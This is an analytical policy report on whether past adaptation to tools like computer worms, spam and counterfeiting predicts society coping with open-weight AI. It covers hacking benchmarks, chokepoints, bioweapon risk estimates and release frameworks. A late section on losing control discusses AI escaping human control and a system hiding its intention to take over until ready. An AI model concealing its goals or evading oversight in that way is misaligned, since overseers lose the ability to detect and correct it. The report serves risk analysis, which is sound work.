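The eight cases are not a representative sample, even with two failures included. People cite the successes to support an argument, and this report includes robocalls and ransomware because those problems persisted. Six tolerable outcomes in eight cases therefore do not show a 75% success rate. None of the eight is a technology that governments managed to keep scarce, so the cases also cannot show whether restriction would have worked better.

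The cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) were chosen the other way. Most are hazards, such as leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT, where governments did not act on warnings in time. A reader who saw only these cases would instead conclude that societies usually respond too late.

In the same volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examines 88 cases in which someone accused regulators or campaigners of overreacting. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third scientists had not settled the question. Only four met the definition of a false alarm: the US response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease.

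Hansen and Tickner's count depends heavily on that definition, which requires that regulators acted and that there was later "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. An article published by Cambridge Network objects that the confidence level was the researchers' own subjective judgement. The requirement that regulators acted is the bigger problem for tools that anyone can get. The predictions that SATAN would wreck the internet were wrong, but they could not count as a false alarm because no government restricted the program. The count therefore provides little evidence of how often people exaggerate the danger of a technology that governments leave alone.

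Catastrophes raise a more extreme version of the same problem, because nobody is left to record the ones that kill everyone. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with two probabilities. P is the chance that a catastrophe happens, and Q is the chance that humans survive it. By Bayes' rule, the share of surviving worlds with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

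Suppose a catastrophe strikes half of all worlds, and people survive in one in ten of those. Of 100 worlds, 50 have no catastrophe and 5 survive one. Historians in these 55 worlds would find a catastrophe in only 9% of them, although the true rate was 50%. For the same reason, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* warns against concluding that such events must be rare because life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years.

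This bias hardly affects the eight cases, because no worm or forged photograph could have killed the people who would write about it. It matters when someone uses a record of harms people survived to judge a technology that could cause one nobody would survive.

### Whether exposure caused the adaptation

According to the historical argument, exposure to a tool prompts people to build defences. The Morris worm shows how hard this is to test. It led to the founding of CERT within weeks, which looks like adaptation through exposure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson. It cites a 1976 article that counted 339 computer crimes committed in 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security. According to the report, policymakers reacted to individual incidents instead of reforming the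 system, and by the time the internet became commercial, its insecure design was too entrenched to replace.

Both readings fit the events. The worm led to a warning service, but 13 years passed before Microsoft made security its priority. Bommasani and colleagues also have a selection problem, because they looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and such moments favour early action. No one knows whether a more secure internet would have grown as quickly.

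Defenders can also learn from attacks when the public has no access to the attacker's tool. The Bank of Canada learned what to change by studying the fakes it collected. It would have learned much the same if only a few gangs had owned good printers, and there would have been fewer fakes to deal with. With fuzzers, wide access itself helped, because it let outsiders improve the tools and find flaws that the software's makers had missed. Someone who argues for openness needs evidence that public access brought benefits like these.

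Some of the best evidence comes from the publication of software flaws, but it needs careful interpretation. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) concluded in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that publishing a flaw speeds up the patch. In Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blogger plotted the same data, from 2001 to 2003, and found that published flaws had taken longer to fix than privately reported ones. This is probably because researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and software makers fixed those first. The finding that publication speeds up patches therefore depends on adjusting for such differences. The blogger's own attempt to adjust for them fitted the data poorly, so it doesn't settle whether publication helps.

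In most of the cases, exposure to the harm probably motivated people to respond, but the defences took deliberate effort. Worms embarrassed Microsoft, which then spent heavily on making Windows safer. Spam annoyed email users, but much of the pressure on spammers came from card companies' fines and large mail providers' rules. These measures relied on money, law and concentrated control, and a society does not gain those just by being attacked.

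Bernardi and colleagues name three obstacles that can stop a society from using a remedy it already has. Each appears in these histories, and another attack would not have removed any of them by itself. People may not share an understanding of the problem, as at the Ohio nuclear plant whose staff did not know a patch for Slammer existed. Institutions may lack the capacity to act, as in England before WannaCry, when the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether hospitals had followed its warnings. And countries may fail to cooperate, which is why LockBit's leader could remain in Russia after police named him.

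### Who bears the remaining harm

Whether a case counts as a success depends on whose losses you count. A Gmail user may consider spam solved, while someone running a small mail server struggles to get legitimate messages delivered. Canada's counterfeiting rate is very low, but a shopkeeper who accepts a fake $100 note still loses $100. Encryption protects almost everyone who banks online, but much of the harm from it falls on children whose abuse nobody has reported and who cannot take part in the debate.

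The harm can also move to other people while the total falls. After Microsoft made Windows harder to infect, Mirai's author found cameras and home routers that nobody was updating. Ransomware gangs now demand money from small businesses as well as large companies. People who say society has adapted probably tend to be those who are well protected themselves, with a large mail provider, an up-to-date phone and an employer that pays for security.

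Measurements often follow the same pattern, because organisations count what they are responsible for. The Bank of Canada can report the number of fakes per million notes, and scientific journals the number of papers with duplicated images. Neither figure has an equivalent for the people shown in faked intimate pictures. A claim that society adapted to photo editing therefore rests on good figures for journals and very little data on the people it hurt most.

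The improvements are still real. Canada has far fewer fakes than in 2004, and a worm like Slammer would find far fewer open machines today. But "society coped" can mean that the harm fell, that it moved, or that the people affected had to put up with it, and only the first is a reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

### What an analogy can establish

Historical comparisons can be useful even between very different technologies. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. Critics often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of physical objects developed by governments, whereas AI is general-purpose software developed by private companies. Hatz accepts these differences but finds three uses of the analogy that do not require a close match.

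Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave. It also provides warnings. After the Second World War, the Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A plan for another technology could fail for the same reason. Because governments seriously discussed the Baruch Plan, it is also easier to propose something equally ambitious now.

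Hatz's review is limited as evidence that analogies work. It left out studies that made no recommendations for AI, so it favours authors who had found the comparison useful, and it did not test whether any resulting policy succeeded. Hatz also repeats other scholars' warnings that nuclear history happened only once and cannot be rerun with different choices. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which 12 participants used historical cases to think about the future. The organisers thought history made the discussion more realistic and more imaginative, but they had not designed the event to measure this.

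The eight cases can all supply concepts, warnings and examples of remedies. Kephart and White's epidemic threshold explains why an imperfect defence can be enough. The weak keys that export controls left in web browsers are a warning about restrictions that damage a product. The campaign against spammers' banks is a remedy that someone looking only at email might never have considered.

A single case can also disprove a sweeping claim. Encryption shows that putting a powerful tool in everyone's hands doesn't always lead to disaster, and robocalls show that society doesn't always find a way to stop the harm.

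Society coped with Photoshop, but we can use that to forecast whether it will cope with the next tool only if the two are alike in the ways that made coping possible. Vermeer therefore starts with a technology's features before asking which historical model fits.

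## Which conditions hold for open AI models

Someone who downloads an open model can use it to fake a photograph, write a fraudulent email, break into a network or seek help with a biological weapon. These harms differ in how fast defenders can respond, who could stop them and how much damage one attempt can do. A condition that helped society cope with an earlier tool may therefore hold for one use of a model but not another.

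### How long defenders have

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner shares their fear that AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but expects such controls to become ineffective and oppressive if governments try to keep a capability scarce for more than a couple of years.

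This is because training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of performance gets much cheaper once somebody has reached it. Toner therefore distinguishes between a frontier target, which covers whichever models are currently the best, and a fixed-capability target, which covers a particular level of skill, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid. Few organisations can afford to train frontier models, so a government can keep track of them. But the equipment needed to reach a fixed capability shrinks, often from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

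A given misuse requires a fixed level of capability, so restriction can only delay it. Toner's adaptation buffer starts when a frontier model, or a clear forecast, shows what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when they can do it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, as can researchers by recognising dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices. During the buffer, Toner wants governments to help operators of essential services rework their security, and companies to build new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers get them.

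The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the buffer for hacking in July 2026. Its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, the best open model tested, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The higher figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this second comparison weaker because there were fewer simulations than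 short tasks. The simulated networks also had no defenders. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The open models were also cheaper. One full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model that did not get as far.

Other measurements give similar gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks at GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the time from when a public closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights were released.

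| Source | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, combined index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release | 64 days |

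When the best models are improving quickly, a model that is only slightly behind in time can still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Four to seven months is enough time for some defences. PHP's developers took 71 days to patch a flaw after researchers showed how to attack it, and Microsoft had patched the flaw behind Slammer six months before the worm appeared. Other defences took years. The Bank of Canada adopted its new strategy in 2002 and began issuing better banknotes two years later, and thirteen years passed between the Morris worm and Microsoft's decision to put security first.

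That comparison is a little unfair to AI, because most of the earlier defenders had no buffer at all. Worms were already spreading when Microsoft redesigned Windows, and the company could take years over the work because each outbreak did bearable damage and taught it something. Defenders of open AI models can likewise keep working after a release if each misuse does limited damage, although people will be harmed in the meantime. They have to finish within the buffer only if a single misuse could be catastrophic.

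The buffer may also shrink. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

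Suppose the pace of progress does double and open models are six months behind. If open developers speed up equally and stay the same distance behind in ability, their lag shrinks to three months. If they stay six months behind, defenders still have six months to prepare for each new danger but face twice as many dangers in that time. Defenders gain time only if open models fall more than six months behind, and Mozilla's figures suggest the gap is shrinking. The length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the acceleration at Anthropic is a good reason to doubt that both will.

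A buffer can also disappear after a release. Toner mentions that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking.

### Who can repair the weakness

Shevlane and Dafoe had doubts about AI because its misuse exploits social habits. Digital systems are the easiest to change on a large scale, while physical and social ones are often much harder. AI automates things people do, so it can take a person's place in a phone call, an email exchange or an online card game. In a 2019 case they cite, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Few people would want to stop recognising each other by voice to prevent such fraud.

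They also doubted that AI-detection software would solve the problem. The makers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news, found that when they discarded the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. A forger with a copy of the detector can do the same. Catching a cloned voice would require somebody to monitor telephone calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms about real people.

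They tentatively concluded that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would harm security more than help it. They left out the other benefits of publication, which could still justify publishing.

That verdict now looks too pessimistic for hacking, at least where somebody maintains the software. Mozilla, for example, could repair the flaws that Project Glasswing found in Firefox. It has held up better for fraud and faked pictures. Most people cannot reliably spot a cloned voice or an edited photograph, and training has made little difference to how often employees click on phishing links.

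But a harm that exploits a social habit can depend on a few companies' services at a later stage. An employee fooled by a cloned voice still has to send the money through a bank, which can delay a large first payment to an unfamiliar account. The table lists similar chances to intervene against other harms.

| Harm | Who could stop much of it | What would get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Faked intimate images | Large websites that remove them | Private messages, sites that ignore requests |
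| Fraud by email or cloned voice | Banks, mail providers, telephone companies | Payments that a convinced victim insists on making |
| Hacking | Makers of widely used software | Unsupported equipment, owners who do not install patches |
| Biological attack | Suppliers of synthetic DNA and other materials | Orders to suppliers that do not screen |
| Altered models without safeguards | Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face | Copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere |

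The last row draws on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which argues that removing a model from the main hosting sites is a significant barrier for casual users with bad intentions but will not stop determined ones.

A chokepoint is of little use if the company that controls it earns money from the harm, as telephone companies did from robocalls. A software maker may lose customers if it ignores flaws, but a supplier of synthetic DNA loses a sale when it refuses a suspicious order, and the customer may go to a competitor. The supplier's incentives are therefore more like a telephone company's, which suggests that screening will work only if every supplier has to do it.

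Many of the defenders in the table also depend on governments, where resilience attracts less political support than restriction, as Kapoor and Narayanan explain in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Building resilience takes new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and in the United States any of several bodies can block each step. The president can restrict a company almost single-handedly, and the burden then falls on the business that created the risk, which many people find fair. So the condition that someone has both a motive and the means to defend holds for Microsoft and for a large bank, but mostly fails for a water utility, whose defence depends on somebody else's budget.

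Open models give such organisations a cheap tool. But according to The Next Web, Papadatos of SaferAI argues that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The record of fuzzers and patches supports this point. Hospitals were slow to install free patches before WannaCry, and if a model finds more flaws, the same staff will have more patches to install.

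Harm from open models is less visible than harm from counterfeit banknotes or fast worms was. The Bank of Canada could study every fake that reached it. Tse and colleagues note that the developer of an open model has to rely on indirect signs, such as misuse of similar closed models and reports from victims. People will still notice when a hospital stops working, but they may not learn whether an open model helped the attackers. This makes it harder to tell whether a release caused harm and to learn from it.

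### Many fields at once

Each earlier tool mainly created problems for one group of defenders. Central banks dealt with scanners and mail providers dealt with spam, and they could work independently. A new general model may be better than the last one at fraud, hacking, image-making and biology all at once. Banks, software companies and health agencies would then have to respond in the same few months, while competing for the attention of the same legislators and some of the same specialists.

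Suppose five fields each have an 80% chance of adapting in time. If their chances are independent, all five adapt only about a third of the time. If they all depend on one overstretched government, they may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is an 80% chance that all five adapt and a 20% chance that none does. On average one field fails in both cases, but when all five fail together, there is no unaffected field that can lend people or money to the others.

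Toner considers this one of the main ways adaptation could fail. If several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, together with economic disruption and international tension, Toner does not "particularly like our chances".

Derek Thompson, whose essay prompted Kapoor and Narayanan's, also worried about breadth. He argued that AI could quickly become dangerous in many areas and in ways its developers had not foreseen. Kapoor and Narayanan see this as a reason to invest in resilience. A policy of restriction relies on one barrier, and a single advance that made training much cheaper could break it for every field at once. Defences spread across society do not share that weakness, and many of them, such as better screening of DNA orders, work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

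This answer copes with unforeseen sources of danger better than it copes with limited time. A defence that works against any attacker usually works in only one field. Backups help a hospital recover from any ransomware, but not from an epidemic. Bengio and colleagues list some measures that apply across fields, including incident response plans, public education, outside audits and insurance. Most of these help people notice a problem or recover from it, and few would block an attack.

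One release can also create a shared weakness. Tse and colleagues note that when many products use the same few open models, a flaw in one model reaches every product that uses it. An open model can become as widespread as Windows without its maker being able to install repairs automatically, as Microsoft can.

### Whether society would survive the first large misuse

Most cases of fraud, faked pictures and hacking do limited damage, even when they badly hurt the victims. Society can learn from them, as it learned from computer worms, although this is less true of an attack on a power grid or on many hospitals at once. Biological weapons are different because a disease can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped, so one successful attack could do more damage than all the earlier misuses of a model combined.

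Scott Alexander expects smaller incidents before any catastrophe. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he argues that the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once one has begun, as it did after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Most biological attacks by people outside governments have killed nobody. AI will presumably make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an attack that would have killed one person might kill two. Governments would then panic and ban open weights. Alexander therefore sees no need to campaign for a ban in advance and would give supporters of open models a chance to be right.

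Alexander acknowledges the weak point in this argument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the interval between slight help and enormous help. A simple model shows how much depends on these two quantities. If noticeable attempts happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, and the interval lasts *t* years, the chance of at least one warning is

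1 − e^(−rt)

The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Interval between slight and enormous help | One attempt every two years | Two attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 86% |
| 6 months | 22% | 63% |

Alexander thinks AI will probably make attempts more frequent and deadlier, which would move the odds towards the right-hand column. Faster progress moves them down the table. Alexander also expects damage from hacking to alarm governments even if no biological attack occurs. That is plausible, but such a government might spend its money on network security without adding rules for DNA suppliers.

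A warning would also have to come early enough to be useful. A ban after the first small attack would stop new releases, but it could not recall the model the attacker used or any stronger one already in circulation. The ban might prevent something worse if the best open model at that time offered attackers only slight help. If that model already offered a great deal of help, governments would have to rely on their other defences. Investigators would also have to be able to tell that AI was involved, which is harder when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

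*When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* estimates that open models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average until better biological defences exist. The post was written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and said it could not rule out that the model had this ability. The estimate is an average over many possible futures. In most years nobody would die, but in a few an attack would start a pandemic.

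The post bases this estimate on COVID-19, which it says killed around 30 million people, and on a judgement that open models would add "somewhat more than 0.1%" to the yearly chance of such a pandemic. Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33%, or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. The post does allow for one attack inspiring others, but the estimate is still a judgement about how many competent people would attempt such an attack. One reader thought the 0.1% was too low, while another pointed out that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive plan available.

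The post still concludes that releasing these models would probably do more good than harm. Its author sees a roughly 30% chance that AI systems will escape human control and take over, and thinks open weights reduce that danger by helping outside researchers study safety and making the public more aware of what AI can do. If this benefit is smaller than the author thinks, the case for release fails, because the author values the expected deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the other benefits are that large. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, since smaller ones were easier to work with. The author agreed that the benefit was very uncertain and declined to campaign for or against release.

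That conclusion applies only up to a certain level of capability. The post predicts that open release will become harmful once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast. METR's central figures imply that help from AI alone had made progress at Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast, though its lower estimates are below 1.5 and METR measured something slightly different. If the central figures are right and open models stay a few months behind, they could pass the post's limit during 2027.

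Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a capable model is not enough, because an attacker also needs materials and practical skill. They want better screening of DNA orders, and they want governments to track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to try to get past the controls to find gaps. The 2025 post largely agrees with them about the remedy. Its author thinks much better screening, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but would do less against models that can help design new weapons.

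Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data could also help. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering resists later tampering ten times as well as safeguards added after training, though it can also remove useful knowledge. That loss should matter less in biology than in hacking, because few customers of a general model need detailed virology. According to the post, such measures might make the risk two or three times smaller. Tse and colleagues caution that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it.

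Suppose screening removed 60% of the expected deaths and filtering halved the rest. The post's 100,000 expected deaths a year would fall to 20,000, a large improvement but still a very large number to accept for releasing software. So these writers disagree less about whether chokepoints exist in biology than about whether governments will secure them in time. Banks, card companies and central banks controlled the historical chokepoints, often for decades beforehand. In biology, much of the control still has to be built, and it has to be finished before the first successful attack rather than by learning from it.

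### Losing control of AI itself

So far the danger has come from people. Toner says the argument about adaptation buffers does not cover the possibility of AI systems escaping human control. Societies have long experience with criminals using new tools, but they have never faced machines more capable than the people trying to stop them.

The eight histories offer almost no evidence on this question. The nearest case is the Morris worm, which spread further than its author intended but could not adapt when administrators began to disconnect their computers. Alexander's expectation of small early warnings does not apply here either, as Alexander acknowledges, because a sufficiently intelligent system that wanted to take over would try to hide its intention until it was ready.

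It is less clear that open release makes the danger of losing control of a model worse. Alexander notes that nobody yet knows how to make closed models reliably safe, and expects them to stay about six months ahead of open ones. If their makers do learn how, they would have those months to prepare for dangerous open models. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they assess because they find no substantial evidence that openness increases it. But the maker of a closed model can at least shut it down on computers the maker controls. Past adaptation to human misuse is not evidence about loss of control, so anyone who relies on the historical argument needs separate evidence here.

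### Tying release to society's readiness

If defences take longer for some harms than for others, developers could delay a release until the slowest important defence is ready. This is the main idea of the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026. Tse and colleagues judge a release by four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how much harm society can withstand. The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that risk is acceptable. A model that is too dangerous to release one year may therefore be safe enough the next, after suppliers have started screening orders or hospitals have improved their security.

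The framework sets a stricter limit for open models than for closed ones. A developer can judge a closed model with its filters and monitoring in place, but for an open model it has to consider what a skilled team could make the model do after removing every safeguard. The result places the model in one of three zones.

- **Green.** The remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for altered versions, and the developer releases the weights.
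- **Yellow.** The risk is tolerable only with extra precautions, such as giving the model to approved researchers first or offering it as an online service while testing continues.
- **Red.** The model crosses a limit for a danger such as biological or cyber attack, and the developer suspends the release.

The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, but security partners had only two weeks with it, and Z.AI was judging its own product. Under the framework, developers also make an overall judgement without a separate test for each factor, so a company that wants to publish can always rate society's resilience a little higher. It is also unclear whose readiness should count. Weights published in Beijing are available the same day to people who might attack a well-defended bank in London or a rural clinic with one part-time technician.

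*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that companies should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be reduced effectively, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also calls for governments to invest in preparedness at the same time. The usual alternative is to ask how much risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions compound. If each release raises the total risk by 10% and each developer compares its model only with the previous one, every increase looks minor, but after seven releases the risk has almost doubled.

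All these proposals face the objection that somebody else may publish a similar model anyway. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American ban on open models would leave Chinese developers, who already make most of the capable ones, to build them. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to companies that deliver open models meeting standards for performance and safety. American researchers could then share their safeguards with China, much as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

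Raschka's figures support the objection to a purely American ban. On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Removing all American open models would therefore have left the buffer at 93 days, while removing all Chinese ones might have lengthened it by about three months. The figures give less support to Hedlin's remedy, because a safer American model may win over honest businesses, but a criminal can still choose the most dangerous model available.

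An agreement that included Chinese developers would have more effect, and it may be possible. Z.AI helped write the framework, and Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. Hedlin thinks an agreement would be easier if both countries had advanced open models, because each would be giving up something comparable. An agreement would also give the field the kind of common rule that Shevlane and Dafoe recommended. Until the field has one, a cautious developer controls only its own release date, and the buffer ends for everybody as soon as anyone publishes a comparable model.
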